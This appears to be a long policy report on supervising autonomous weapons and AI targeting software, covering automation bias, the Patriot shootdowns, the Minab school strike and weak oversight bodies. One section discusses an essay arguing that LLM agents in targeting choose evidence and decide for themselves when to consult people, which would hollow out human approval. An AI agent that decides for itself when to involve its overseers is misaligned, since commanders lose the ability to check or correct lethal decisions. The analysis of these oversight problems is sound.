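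Ukraine made its drone forces a separate branch in 2024, while Western European forces have mostly attached drones to existing units. The French Army's 61st Artillery Regiment, at Chaumont, flies drones and hosts a drone school. Britain has spread its drone units across the services, with the Royal Navy's 700X Naval Air Squadron, the RAF's 216 Squadron and the Army's 32 Regiment Royal Artillery. Germany's brigade in Lithuania is due to receive its first Virtus and HX-2 munitions. Poland has moved somewhat further towards central control, setting up an inspectorate for unmanned weapons in 2025.

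Giving drones to every unit makes sense while an operator picks each target, because an infantry soldier already knows what a legitimate target looks like and mainly needs to learn to fly. Supervising weapons that pick their own targets is a different skill, and soldiers who do it twice a year between other duties are unlikely to be good at it. Armies could reasonably give piloted drones to every squad and, at first, keep autonomous ones with units whose main job is to operate them. Those units would also build up a record of each weapon's mistakes, which tends to be lost when the weapons are spread across many units.

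### What a supervisor has to know

A soldier supervising the hunting munition from the earlier examples, which searches a marked area for military vehicles, has to know what its software recognises and what it misidentifies. A list of target types is not enough, because the soldier also needs to have seen on the screen what a tractor looks like when the software classifies it as a tank.

The munition selects targets much less reliably among civilian trucks than on a test range. A supervisor who has used it successfully for a month in open country therefore has to trust it less when the unit moves towards a town, even though the munition is the same. This does not come naturally, because people usually trust equipment more the longer it works.

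A supervisor who may need to stop an attack must know the latest point at which a stop command works, where the munition goes after receiving it, and what happens if jamming blocks it. Stopping too readily is also dangerous, because an enemy launcher that survives may kill friendly soldiers.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that armed forces should stop describing this job as control. In its view, "meaningful human control", the phrase in British and Dutch policy, assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage every detail. The paper proposes borrowing from mission command, the doctrine in which a leader states the purpose, sets the acceptable risk and lets subordinates decide how to do the job. That is a better description of a person in charge of 30 drones.

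Autonomous weapons are only partly comparable to human subordinates. Unlike a munition, a lieutenant can ask what the captain meant, notice that the order no longer makes sense, and be punished for ignoring the law. When Hepworth and colleagues themselves ask whether machines can meet the principles of mission command, they answer "yes and no" for several of them. They also say that mission command depends on trust, which depends on competence at the assigned task. A commander can judge a weapon's competence only from tests, and so has to know what the tests covered.

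### Four checks a minute

A supervisor needs time to use this knowledge. Suppose a group of munitions reports 20 possible targets at once, the attacks land in 60 seconds, and a person needs 15 seconds to check each target properly. One supervisor can check four targets before the attacks land, leaving 16 unchecked. Checking all 20 in time would take five supervisors, since one person would need five minutes.

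Even four checks is optimistic. If the supervisor was doing something else and takes ten seconds to understand the screen, the remaining 50 seconds are enough for only three full checks. The unit then needs seven supervisors working without overlap.

Suppose that two of the 20 targets are civilian vehicles and the supervisor picks four at random to check. The chance of checking at least one of the two is about 37 per cent, and the chance of checking both is about 3 per cent. A screen that listed the targets with the lowest confidence scores first would improve these odds if low scores were a good guide to the software's mistakes. A truck misidentified as a tank with high confidence would go to the bottom of the list.

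The supervisor could also look at all 20 targets for three seconds each, which is probably what would happen in practice. A report afterwards could truthfully record that a person had reviewed every target, but three seconds is too short to do much more than agree with the software.

If 20 munitions find targets within a minute and one supervisor has time to check only four, the result depends mostly on what happens to the other 16. If the munitions attack unless someone stops them, those 16 attacks go ahead unchecked. If they wait for approval, the commander loses four-fifths of the attack. A ship under missile attack cannot wait for approval, but a unit hunting supply trucks usually can, or it can stagger the attacks over five minutes so that one person has time to check them all. Commanders should decide beforehand whether the munitions need approval, and they could quickly find out whether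 their staff is large enough by running a timed exercise.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi missiles successfully. They also shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

On 23 March 2003 an RAF Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, because of the way it was flying. The aircraft appeared to be heading towards the battery and did not answer its electronic identification signal. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

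The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found several causes. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The software's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad, covering many missiles from around the world and not just the threat from Iraq. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor view of what else was in the sky. The inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed if the crew had waited.

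The inquiry described the crew as fully trained, and they acted as their training had prepared them to. But their instructors had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had concentrated on generic threats instead of Iraq's weapons or spotting false alarms.

Ten days later a Patriot unit detected what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, but there was no missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the officer in charge ordered the launchers to be ready, apparently without intending to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. It destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot radar's signal for a threat and attacked the radar, but nobody was hurt.

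The human role differed in the two fatal cases. In the first, a person in the loop approved the launch. In the second, people supervising an automatic weapon changed a setting without expecting the consequence. Neither arrangement saved the aircraft, because both crews believed a false picture of the situation. A rule requiring human approval would have addressed only the second case.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot in January 2005. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot radars had probably observed friendly aircraft millions of times, and even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually. But two of the 11 targets that Patriot engaged, or 18 per cent, were friendly. The task force criticised the identification equipment, the poor links between air-defence units, and a largely automatic operating style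 that taught crews to trust the software. It recommended more operator involvement and control, with new displays, software and training to make that possible.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Army's response, later doubted that the Army had solved the training problem. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argues that people are bad at watching a machine that seldom needs them, and that routine drills do not give operators the expertise to question its decisions. Without that expertise, putting a person back in the loop achieves little. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 Georgetown University study, compared Patriot with the Navy's Aegis system and found that the services used similar technology differently, with the Navy keeping its crews more closely involved. This suggests that the Army could have done better with the technology it had.

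### Experiments on automation bias

The largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting is probably *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, saw a suggestion from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The researchers varied how they described the adviser and how hard the task was.

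People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much. Over-reliance levelled off among people who knew the most. Task difficulty, participants' confidence and the way the researchers described the AI also made a difference.

This result suggests but does not prove that a short introduction to AI could take soldiers from too much suspicion to too much trust. The researchers measured what participants already knew and did not train any of them, so the people who knew a little may have differed in other ways. The participants were also members of the public answering a survey, with no lives at stake and no officer waiting for an answer. An army could settle the question by randomly assigning recruits different amounts of instruction and then testing them.

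In *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, describe two experiments with more than 500 people. Participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, decided which kind one of them was, and then heard a robot's opinion. The robot's advice was random, and the researchers had warned that it could be wrong. When it disagreed, most participants changed their minds. Their accuracy fell from about 70 to about 50 per cent, which is no better than chance. The participants were students and online volunteers, and the images went by so fast that everyone was unsure. Soldiers who knew the weapon might resist the advice better, but a supervisor with three seconds per target would be unsure too.

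Few experiments with serving soldiers have been published, but one from the 1940s is still relevant to supervising autonomous weapons. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had British airmen watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more after the first half hour, which is a good reason to keep supervisors' shifts short. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed officers at American war colleges and reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2023 that they could support using AI-enabled weapons they did not fully trust. That may be a healthy attitude, or officers may expect to use such weapons whatever they think of them. It is unclear which from the survey, because it covered officers' opinions rather than what they do when the software disagrees with them.

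### What forces teach now

Most of the training that armed forces have announced teaches troops to fly and fight with drones. LaNeve has made Fort Rucker in Alabama the Army's centre of excellence for drone autonomy. The three-week Unmanned Advanced Lethality Course there teaches soldiers to fly, build and repair drones and to attack with them. The Marine Corps has introduced standard courses for attack-drone operators and instructors. In his drone memorandum of July 2025, Hegseth said he expected combat training to include "drone wars" between opposing units within a year.

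These courses are useful, and pilots who have flown in jamming will understand why a weapon goes off course. But steering a drone into a truck gives pilots practice at choosing targets themselves, not at overruling software that has chosen one. The armed forces publish little about how many hours, if any, operators spend learning to recognise a weapon's mistakes. Directive 3000.09 requires officials to confirm that training is adequate before they field an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, but it lets them decide what counts as adequate.

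Armies could copy a training method from airport security. Screening machines sometimes insert a false image of a weapon into the scan of a passenger's bag, because real weapons are so rare that screeners would otherwise get no practice and supervisors could not measure how many they miss. An instructor could similarly add wrong targets to a simulated attack. If the software's true error rate is 1 in 1,000, a trainee who checks 200 targets will probably see no errors. If the instructor makes ten of the 200 targets wrong, they can measure how many the trainee catches. Too many wrong targets would teach trainees to distrust everything, so the number should fall as they improve.

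Exercises can test the whole unit. The British exercise in Kenya tested whether ordinary soldiers could work the HX-2. The American corps trials could also test supervision if their planners arranged in advance to record how often supervisors wrongly stopped an attack or wrongly allowed one. Those figures would help commanders decide how many targets to give each supervisor.

Commanders need a different education, because they set the area, the time limit and the number of supervisors, often without touching the weapon. The Army's 49B field will give some officers graduate-level knowledge of AI, but most officers who order an attack will come from the infantry, armour or artillery. *The Modern War Journal* (2026), published by the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point, carries articles on educating officers for modern war and on AI and mission command. Reading them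 is a poor substitute for planning an attack from a weapon's test results and then seeing in simulation what the weapon hits.

In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee criticizes the "slow and incomplete" use of lessons from modern battlefields in American training and doctrine. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, expects the US military to have more difficulty adopting AI in physical autonomous systems than in intelligence analysis and decision support. If that slows adoption, instructors would have more time to catch up.

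### The Pentagon's uncounted AI workforce

The specialists meant to advise operators and commanders are hard to plan for because the Pentagon doesn't know how many it has. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an audit of the department's AI workforce, found that the department could not fully identify who belonged to that workforce or which posts needed AI skills. The department had described the relevant kinds of work and listed some occupations, such as computer scientists. But it had not assigned responsibility or set a timetable for the remaining steps, which included marking those jobs in its personnel databases and creating a qualification programme.

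The audit covered people with AI skills, which probably excludes most drone operators. Operators are still affected, because a service that does not know which units have AI experts cannot send one to a battalion that needs help with a weapon's odd behaviour, and cannot forecast how many 390A technicians or 49B officers to train.

GAO made three recommendations, and the Pentagon partly agreed with all of them:

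| Recommendation | What the Pentagon said in 2024 | Status at GAO's last update, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Assign responsibility for defining and identifying the AI workforce | Will issue guidance and finish by March 2027 | Open |
| Set a timetable for the work | Will code the jobs in its databases by September 2026, but needs more money | Open |
| Make the personnel plan consistent with the department's strategy | Has updated the plan | Partly addressed |

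On the third, GAO found that the new personnel plan included trials of ways to recruit AI talent and measures such as time to hire. But the Pentagon's plans still used different terms, including "innovation workforce" and "digital talent", for overlapping groups. By September 2025 the Pentagon had sent GAO nothing further on any of the three.

*U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that in September 2026, the target month for assigning the job codes, Hegseth announced new career paths for what he called "a new generation of autonomous warfighters". The new career fields could solve part of the problem, because a soldier with the code 390A is easy to count, but they do not cover the civilians, contractors and officers in other branches who also work on AI. Project Agincourt's instructions to the services on robotics careers, due on 4 December, were a chance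 to require one set of job codes for all the services, so that the new command would at least know whom it could call on.

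## Targeting doctrine and civilian harm

Even a well-trained operator can attack the wrong thing if people or software chose the target badly beforehand. Targeting, as armed forces use the term, runs from the first sighting of a possible target to an assessment of the attack's effects, and software now helps at every step. In February 2026, American strikes hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people. Officials have told reporters that some of the staff involved relied too heavily on AI.

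### From finding a target to judging the result

British planners divide targeting into five steps: sense, understand, decide, effect and assess, according to *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a paper from RUSI, a London defence think tank. For example, a drone's camera picks up a vehicle under some trees. Analysts compare the video with radar tracks, intercepted radio calls and older images, and conclude that the vehicle is a missile launcher. A commander, advised by a lawyer, decides whether to attack it, when and with what. A crew carries out the attack. Afterwards someone examines images of the site to find out whether the attack destroyed the launcher and whether it hurt anybody nearby.

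| Step | What software can do | What a person normally decides |
|---|---|---|
| Sense | Spot vehicles in video, send another sensor to look | Where to look, and for what |
| Understand | Combine reports, identify objects, filter out what seems irrelevant | Whether the object is a military target |
| Decide | Rank targets, suggest weapons | Whether the attack is lawful and worth making |
| Effect (attack) | Guide the weapon and, in an autonomous weapon, select the target | Whether to launch, within what limits, and whether to stop |
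| Assess | Compare images from before and after | What the attack hit, whom it harmed and what to change |

The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals on one screen, generates possible targets and recommends weapons, according to *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, an article by the British campaign group Drone Wars UK. It also reportedly drafts a legal justification for each strike. Lawyers still have to consider each attack, because a weapons review only clears a type of weapon. The British Army wants similar help and has given 26 companies contracts for AI that supports the "decide" step of targeting, according to Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code*. Computer Weekly lists Oracle, BT and Deloitte among the suppliers.

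A commander who approves a target sees only the information that analysts and software provide. A person can therefore make the formal decision even when software has largely determined it.

British forces protect civilians mainly through steps taken before an attack. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK MOD Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR) Baseline Study 2024/25* (2026), a summary of an independent consultant's work, lists strict criteria for choosing targets, long surveillance of daily life around them, cautious estimates of harm to bystanders, and compulsory involvement of legal and policy advisers. The planners and commanders interviewed by the consultant were confident in these checks. But some doubted that the checks could be maintained in a large war, with fewer precision weapons and less time, because they depend on scarce specialists.

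RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* recommends changing how armed forces delegate authority so that they can attack faster, while keeping strong legal and ethical safeguards. That will be difficult without more staff, because a lawyer who can advise properly on ten targets a day can't give the same attention to 200.

### How limits carry a commander's judgment to the weapon

Rules of engagement are orders that set out when, and against whom, troops may use force. They can be stricter than the law, for example by forbidding attacks near a hospital without a general's approval. A soldier can interpret such a rule on the spot, but for a weapon that will act alone, the commander has to turn it into preset limits on area, time and target type.

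Limits on the search area, the search time and the types of target can considerably reduce the risk to civilians. Suppose surveillance shows about 40 civilian trucks in the area where a commander wants to send the hunting munition from the earlier examples. If its software mistakes one truck in 100 for a tank, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that it would misidentify at least one of the 40 is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 per cent. If the commander limits the search to the part of the area where scouts saw the tanks, and only ten trucks are there, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. A shorter search gives other trucks less time to drive in. Restricting the munition to the types of vehicle it recognises most reliably lowers the error rate.

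The commander decides how much risk to accept, using information that the munition doesn't have, but this decision can go out of date. If families fleeing a nearby town drive into the area after launch, the munition will still operate under limits that suited an emptier road. A careful commander would set a search time shorter than traffic usually takes to change, or launch only while someone can watch the road and call the munition off.

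Rules written for people also need to be adapted for autonomous weapons. Many require "positive identification" of a target before an attack. A soldier makes that identification by judgment, but a munition compares a confidence score with a threshold, and the engineer who set the threshold may never have read the rules of engagement. Commanders should at least know what the threshold is. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that the U.S. combatant commands still needed common standards for positive identification, so their commanders may not all mean the same thing by it.

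Air defence shows that preset limits can work. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, published in War on the Rocks, points out that automated systems complete engagements alone, but only within a narrow range of conditions that a person has chosen. Choosing those conditions is fairly easy for a warship, because few civilian objects approach it at the speed of a missile, but much harder for a road that soldiers and farmers share.

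### The unpublished American doctrine

The American joint targeting publication explains how all the services choose what to attack. The Pentagon approved a revised version in April 2026 without announcing it. The revision is unclassified but unpublished, and the newest public edition dates from 2018. Outsiders know the new text only through Bloomberg News, which reviewed it. NDTV carried the Bloomberg report in June.

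A new chapter on the future of targeting says that people currently initiate actions, but it anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". People would move from being in the loop to being on the loop. The chapter adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

The publication also tells the forces not to rely too much on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix adds that automation cannot replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war and the rules of engagement, whatever tools they use. The publication acknowledges that AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, which call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not provide any.

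Few people would object if the software sent a second drone to look at a suspicious vehicle, but letting it attack a target it had selected would be a much bigger step. Bloomberg called the document the most explicit sign so far that the Pentagon is focused on removing people from life-and-death decisions. The quoted passages support a weaker claim, that the drafters expect such systems and want the forces to prepare for them. Doctrine guides commanders but doesn't approve weapons, so an attack drone that chose its own targets would still need senior review. Software that only recommends targets doesn't need that review, so the change could affect it first.

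A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This could be accurate now without holding in the future. The official did not explain which decisions are critical. A list of the decisions that only a person may make would be more informative. Patriot batteries and ships' guns already select and strike targets in their automatic modes, so the second claim holds only if the official did not count their older software as AI.

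### Britain's Digital Targeting Web

In 2025 the British government pledged more than £1 billion for a Digital Targeting Web, meant to connect sensors, "deciders" and weapons across all the services. It promised a basic version in 2026 and delivery in 2027. RUSI describes the web as a continuing effort to join up many systems, with no single finished product. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), the web will set targeting standards, combine data from many sources almost in real time, and support automation and machine learning.

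The human role is less clear. In November 2026, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit British newsroom, obtained slides that described the web as "autonomous by default, human by exception". Read literally, this means that software would continue the process unless something prompted it to request human input.

People play a larger part in public descriptions of the web. According to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, the ministry has said that the web will help people make and prioritise decisions. In one of POST's hypothetical examples, a navy ship detects drones flying towards a British base and destroys some of them. Its data on the rest go automatically to a headquarters, where human decision-makers confirm the threat. General Sir Richard Barrons, who co-wrote the Strategic Defence Review, told MPs in July that AI would manage the data, "supervised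 by clever people", and that the web would support decisions such as ranking targets and allocating them to weapons.

These descriptions may be compatible. "Autonomous by default" could refer to how a radar track reaches a headquarters, a step nobody needs to approve, or to the allocation of weapons. Britain's standard of context-appropriate human involvement is too vague to settle the question, so the definition of an exception matters a lot. If human review were required whenever civilians might be present, people would take part in most attacks on land. If it were required only when the software's confidence was low, nobody would see the cases in which the software was wrong but its confidence was high.

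British officials disagree about how much the web will change targeting. One senior policymaker told researchers that modern targeting policy is "nothing fundamentally different", UK Defence Journal reported. The researchers warned that aiming for a set number of targets in a set time can make a force more lethal but may leave no room for human judgment. The war with Iran showed how human judgment might be lost in this way.

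### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, strikes hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab while it was in session. The investigative outlet Drop Site News counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Bloomberg reported that at least 123 children were killed, in an article The Straits Times carried as *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

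The school was once part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval site, but a wall had separated the two for at least nine years, and satellite images showed the school's brightly painted walls and sports facilities. The US government at first denied striking the area, and President Trump blamed Iran without offering evidence. NPR later confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the United States responsible.

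The causes are less certain because the Pentagon had not released its full report by mid-October. The most detailed account is a September Bloomberg investigation, which relied partly on anonymous officials involved in the inquiry. Bloomberg reported that flawed intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI contributed to the attack. Armed forces keep libraries of possible targets and recheck them before a war. In earlier conflicts this took weeks or months, but this time staff had to reassess and approve more than a thousand targets within days. Some personnel at US Central Command, which conducted the attack, expected Maven to flag outdated information.

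The Pentagon has published nothing that confirms or refutes reports alleging that AI proposed the school as a target. Palantir says that its software does not make lethal decisions and that people select and approve targets.

If Bloomberg's sources are right, the people who approved the strike relied on information they wrongly thought someone or something else had checked. Automation bias would explain part of this, and lack of time probably explains much of the rest. If an analyst needs two hours to recheck a target properly, rechecking a thousand targets in five days would take 50 analysts working eight hours a day. Ten analysts could spend only 24 minutes on each target. Under that pressure, it would be natural to hope the software was catching what they missed.

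After the attack, supporters of military AI argued that people were to blame because they had fed Maven the data. People familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of that data, but that users of such tools often develop a different understanding of how the tools work. Contracts do little good if staff don't know what is in them. An on-screen list of what the software does and doesn't check would be more useful to an analyst with 24 minutes.

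Drone Wars UK reports that Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that reviewers may have missed. Some targeting experts also want software to compare targets with public maps. Either check might have prevented this attack, since the school was recognisable from space. But hurried staff learn to click past warnings. It would be safer if the software blocked any target without recent images until a named officer had accepted the risk.

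Drone Wars UK calculates that with 1,000 targets a day, even a 1 per cent failure rate could cause ten incidents a day in which civilians are hurt. The 1 per cent is hypothetical, and not every mistaken strike hits civilians. But the group is right that the total harm depends on the number of strikes as well as their accuracy. If software halved the rate of mistakes but a force tripled its strikes, the number of mistakes would rise by half.

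Officials said in October that the Pentagon's report had been nearly complete for several months, but Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it back until after the November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. Draft defence bills in both chambers of Congress would try to force the report's release. While the report remains secret, outsiders cannot tell which check failed, and allies that buy similar software cannot easily learn from the mistake.

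### Do software agents move the decision earlier?

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026), the philosopher Jovana Davidovic expects agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to take over more of the work that goes wrong in cases like this. Such an agent can plan its own steps, operate other tools and remember the results. An officer might tell it in ordinary language to find out which of several trucks is carrying a hostage. The agent would choose which sensors to use, decide which conflicting reports to believe, and judge whether it was confident enough or needed to ask a person.

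Davidovic argues that the selection and interpretation of evidence largely determine which targets a force attacks. Human judgment can serve the purposes people demand it for, such as safety and responsibility, only if it helps to explain why an attack happened. If an agent has selected and interpreted the evidence, an officer's final approval explains little. Davidovic compares the officer to a prosecutor who charges an innocent person because the police left an alibi out of the file. The omission explains the charge, even though the prosecutor signed the papers.

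A critic could reply that this argument applies equally to human staff. They have always decided what to pass on to commanders, and nobody thinks that a commander with a human staff exercises no judgment. Davidovic could answer that human analysts exercise judgment too and can be held responsible for it. That is a good answer for assigning responsibility, but for protecting civilians it matters more whether anyone can notice an omission in time, whether a person or a machine made it.

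Many legal systems require police and prosecutors to disclose evidence that helps the accused. A similar rule could require a targeting system to show the date of its newest image, the reports it set aside, and any sign that the target might be civilian. Ordinary fixed code would have to enforce the rule because, as Davidovic points out, an agent that interprets its own instructions about when to consult a person is in effect deciding for itself when to do so.

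Davidovic doubts that people could supervise such agents in real time without help from another AI system, because the agents process far too much information. This argument is convincing for a thousand targets in a few days, but less convincing for a few strikes planned over weeks, when analysts can go back to the original images. Another objection is that people exercise judgment when they design and test the software. Davidovic replies that an agent sets its own intermediate goals and changes its plans as it remembers more, so neither its developers' intentions nor its commander's can fully explain a particular attack.

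That reply applies much less to the hunting munition, which does one job within limits that a commander sets. Davidovic accepts that human control can reduce the risks of target recognition in one-way attack drones. So a munition searching a small area may leave more room for human judgment than an agent whose list of targets an officer approves. Yet Directive 3000.09 requires senior review of the munition and probably does not cover the agent.

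It is unclear how far armed forces already use such agents. Davidovic's main example is Lattice, Anduril's battle-management software, but no public evidence shows that it runs on such an agent. In June the Pentagon announced that it was building a network of AI agents for targeting and other tasks, and said that human judgment would stay at the centre of every targeting decision. According to War on the Rocks, Maven ran Anthropic's Claude during the war with Iran.

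An army could test Davidovic's argument in an exercise. It could plant outdated and contradictory records in the intelligence, have AI agents draw up a target list, and count how many planted errors the approving officers caught, then repeat the exercise with human analysts. If officers caught most of the errors in both cases, their judgment would still be an effective check. If they caught far fewer with the agents, Davidovic would be right to call their approval window-dressing.

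Davidovic considers a ban on such agents unrealistic and recommends new testing methods, guardrails that a language model cannot reinterpret, and limits on how far removed human judgment may be from the final attack. The War on the Rocks article urges allied governments to agree on which judgments must remain human before they fully integrate the software. A good first choice would be the judgment of whether a building is still military.

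### What became of the American civilian-harm offices

The Pentagon had been building an organisation to prevent mistakes like the one at Minab. In August 2022 it issued a plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions. The DoD Inspector General found that by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. The department had hired specialists, opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to advise commands, and begun work on a database of incidents. The Army had also restarted a school for red teams, whose members challenge a plan before an attack and look for mistaken targets.

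That February the acting under secretary for policy and the Army secretary each proposed eliminating or greatly reducing the centre. In May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the centre. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but most of the work had stopped anyway. As of September 2025, the programme's steering committee had not met since December 2024. The Army had stopped paying for the database and the red-team instructors, and the centre had lost many of its staff and leaders.

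The law still requires the Pentagon to run the centre and to follow a policy on civilian casualties. The inspector general recommended a plan for complying, but the under secretary for policy did not agree that one was needed and said that reviews were under way. The Joint Staff said the department was still meeting its legal duties. The inspector general also found problems that predated the cuts, including slow hiring and a steering committee that did not assign responsibility for the actions until December 2024.

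No published evidence links the cuts to the Minab attack, but a red team might well have asked when someone had last looked at the building. Officials at the commands told the inspector general that losing the programme's staff and money increased the risk of civilian casualties. The revised targeting publication contains new material on reducing civilian harm, but it will not help much if few people are left to apply it.

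The Pentagon still reports civilian casualties to Congress each year. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* attributes 153 civilian deaths and 243 injuries to American operations in 2025, all from three air strikes on Yemen in April. Central Command was still assessing 15 other incidents there. Officials count a case if American forces more likely than not caused the harm. For the three strikes, they relied on intelligence, images and public sources because the fighting prevented site visits and interviews.

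The entries for those strikes give the date, place, type of operation and number of casualties, but not whether software helped to choose the target. The figures therefore cannot show whether AI is making American strikes safer or more dangerous. Recording the use of such software in each entry would take almost no extra work.

### What Britain records

The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledged in its April 2026 summary that Britain keeps no central register of incidents or allegations of civilian harm. Experts compare allegations with strike records and dismiss most of them, either for lack of evidence or because British forces were not operating in the place named. Nobody systematically records the allegations or the reasons for dismissing them. The targeting policy doesn't specify who should investigate or how, and older arrangements for tracking casualties and making amends are no longer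 used.

The ministry sees the small number of known incidents as evidence that its careful preparation works. That may be right, but a force that doesn't track allegations would probably know of few incidents even if it had harmed many people. Britain has acknowledged killing only one civilian in ten years of bombing the Islamic State group in Iraq and Syria, according to *Secrecy around UK military civilian harm ‘risks undermining public confidence’* by Airwars, which monitors civilian casualties. Airwars went to a tribunal for the documents on that death and lost in January 2026, although the judges criticised the lack of any published procedure.

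The consultant recommended that the UK Ministry of Defence track allegations of civilian harm, formalise investigations and make more use of public sources, such as videos posted online, to check what a strike did. By April officials were preparing advice to ministers. Airwars' *The UK Ministry of Defence admits it lacks tools* (2026) reports that the full study will remain unpublished and argues that the gaps may put Britain in breach of its international commitments.

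A register of civilian harm allegations will matter more once British forces use weapons that choose their own targets. If one software fault causes mistaken attacks in five places, officials who handle each allegation separately may see them as unrelated accidents. They could find the common cause if each record included the type of weapon, the software version and the limits its commander had set.

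## Auditors, ethics panels and legislatures

People outside the chain of command can correct an armed force only if they can see its records and force it to change. Few who oversee autonomous weapons can do both. Ethics officials may see a project early but can usually only advise. Auditors can demand documents, but a defence ministry may ignore their recommendations. Legislators can pass laws and refuse funding, but they often know the least about the weapons.

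| Overseer | What it can see | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's Responsible AI Division | What the services and project teams share | Little; it issues guidance and tools |
| British ministry's AI ethics panel | What officials bring to it | Nothing; it advises |
| Pentagon inspector general | Most of the department's records | A response to its recommendations |
| GAO | Most federal records, with limits on intelligence | A response to its recommendations |
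| US Congress | Reports required by law, hearings, classified briefings | New laws, spending limits, testimony |
| British parliamentary committees | Public evidence, and whatever secret material ministers choose to share | A written reply |
| German Bundestag | Large defence contracts, plans for armed missions abroad | It can reject both |

GAO is more independent of the Pentagon than the Pentagon's own inspector general is. The defense secretary can stop the inspector general from pursuing an investigation on national security grounds, but must tell Congress. The president can also dismiss the inspector general, as President Trump did in January 2025. GAO works for Congress, so the Pentagon cannot stop its investigations. According to GAO's *Recommendations for Congress*, when a department leaves a problem unsolved, GAO can refer it to Congress, which can legislate, hold hearings or use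 its control of the budget.

### The Pentagon's responsible AI tenets

The Pentagon uses the term "responsible AI" for its approach to making AI safe, lawful and trustworthy. It began with the five ethical principles of 2020, which require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defense issued a memorandum with six tenets for putting the principles into practice:

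- **Governance:** the department and each service set up bodies and rules for overseeing AI.
- **Warfighter trust:** troops receive training, and developers test systems, monitor them in real time and collect users' feedback.
- **Product and acquisition lifecycle:** teams manage risks from design through purchase and use.
- **Requirements validation:** the written requirements for an AI system include responsible AI.
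- **Responsible AI ecosystem:** the department works with companies, universities and allies, partly to promote shared norms.
- **AI workforce:** the department recruits, trains and keeps people who can do all this.

The tenets are not binding in the way that Directive 3000.09 is. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's audit of them, told NPR that they are "a memo" and not a department instruction. But they cover far more than weapons. They apply to software that recommends targets, which the directive leaves out, so they may be the main department-wide policy on its risks.

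A 2022 plan assigned 64 tasks to different parts of the department. The chief digital and AI officer provides guidance, and the services and agencies carry out the tasks, each finding its own staff and money. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks were unfinished.

The small Responsible AI Division works under the chief digital and AI officer. Its staff build assessment tools and lead the department's attempts to make the most advanced AI models fail, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson*, a biography of the division's head. Officials told GAO that the division's task was to speed up adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring, and to streamline regulatory barriers. These aims are often compatible, because troops are quicker to use software they have reason to trust, but they conflict when an assessment goes badly and the project's managers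 want to proceed anyway.

The division's place in the department makes such conflicts harder to win. Until August 2025 the chief digital and AI officer reported directly to the deputy secretary, who can waive the senior review of autonomous weapons. The officer now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose main job is to develop new technology.

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 also changed what "responsible AI" covers. According to GAO, it clarified that the term means using models without suppliers' restrictions on lawful military uses. That rule concerns contract terms, so a targeting program could satisfy it and still mistake buses for missile launchers.

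### The audit of October 2026

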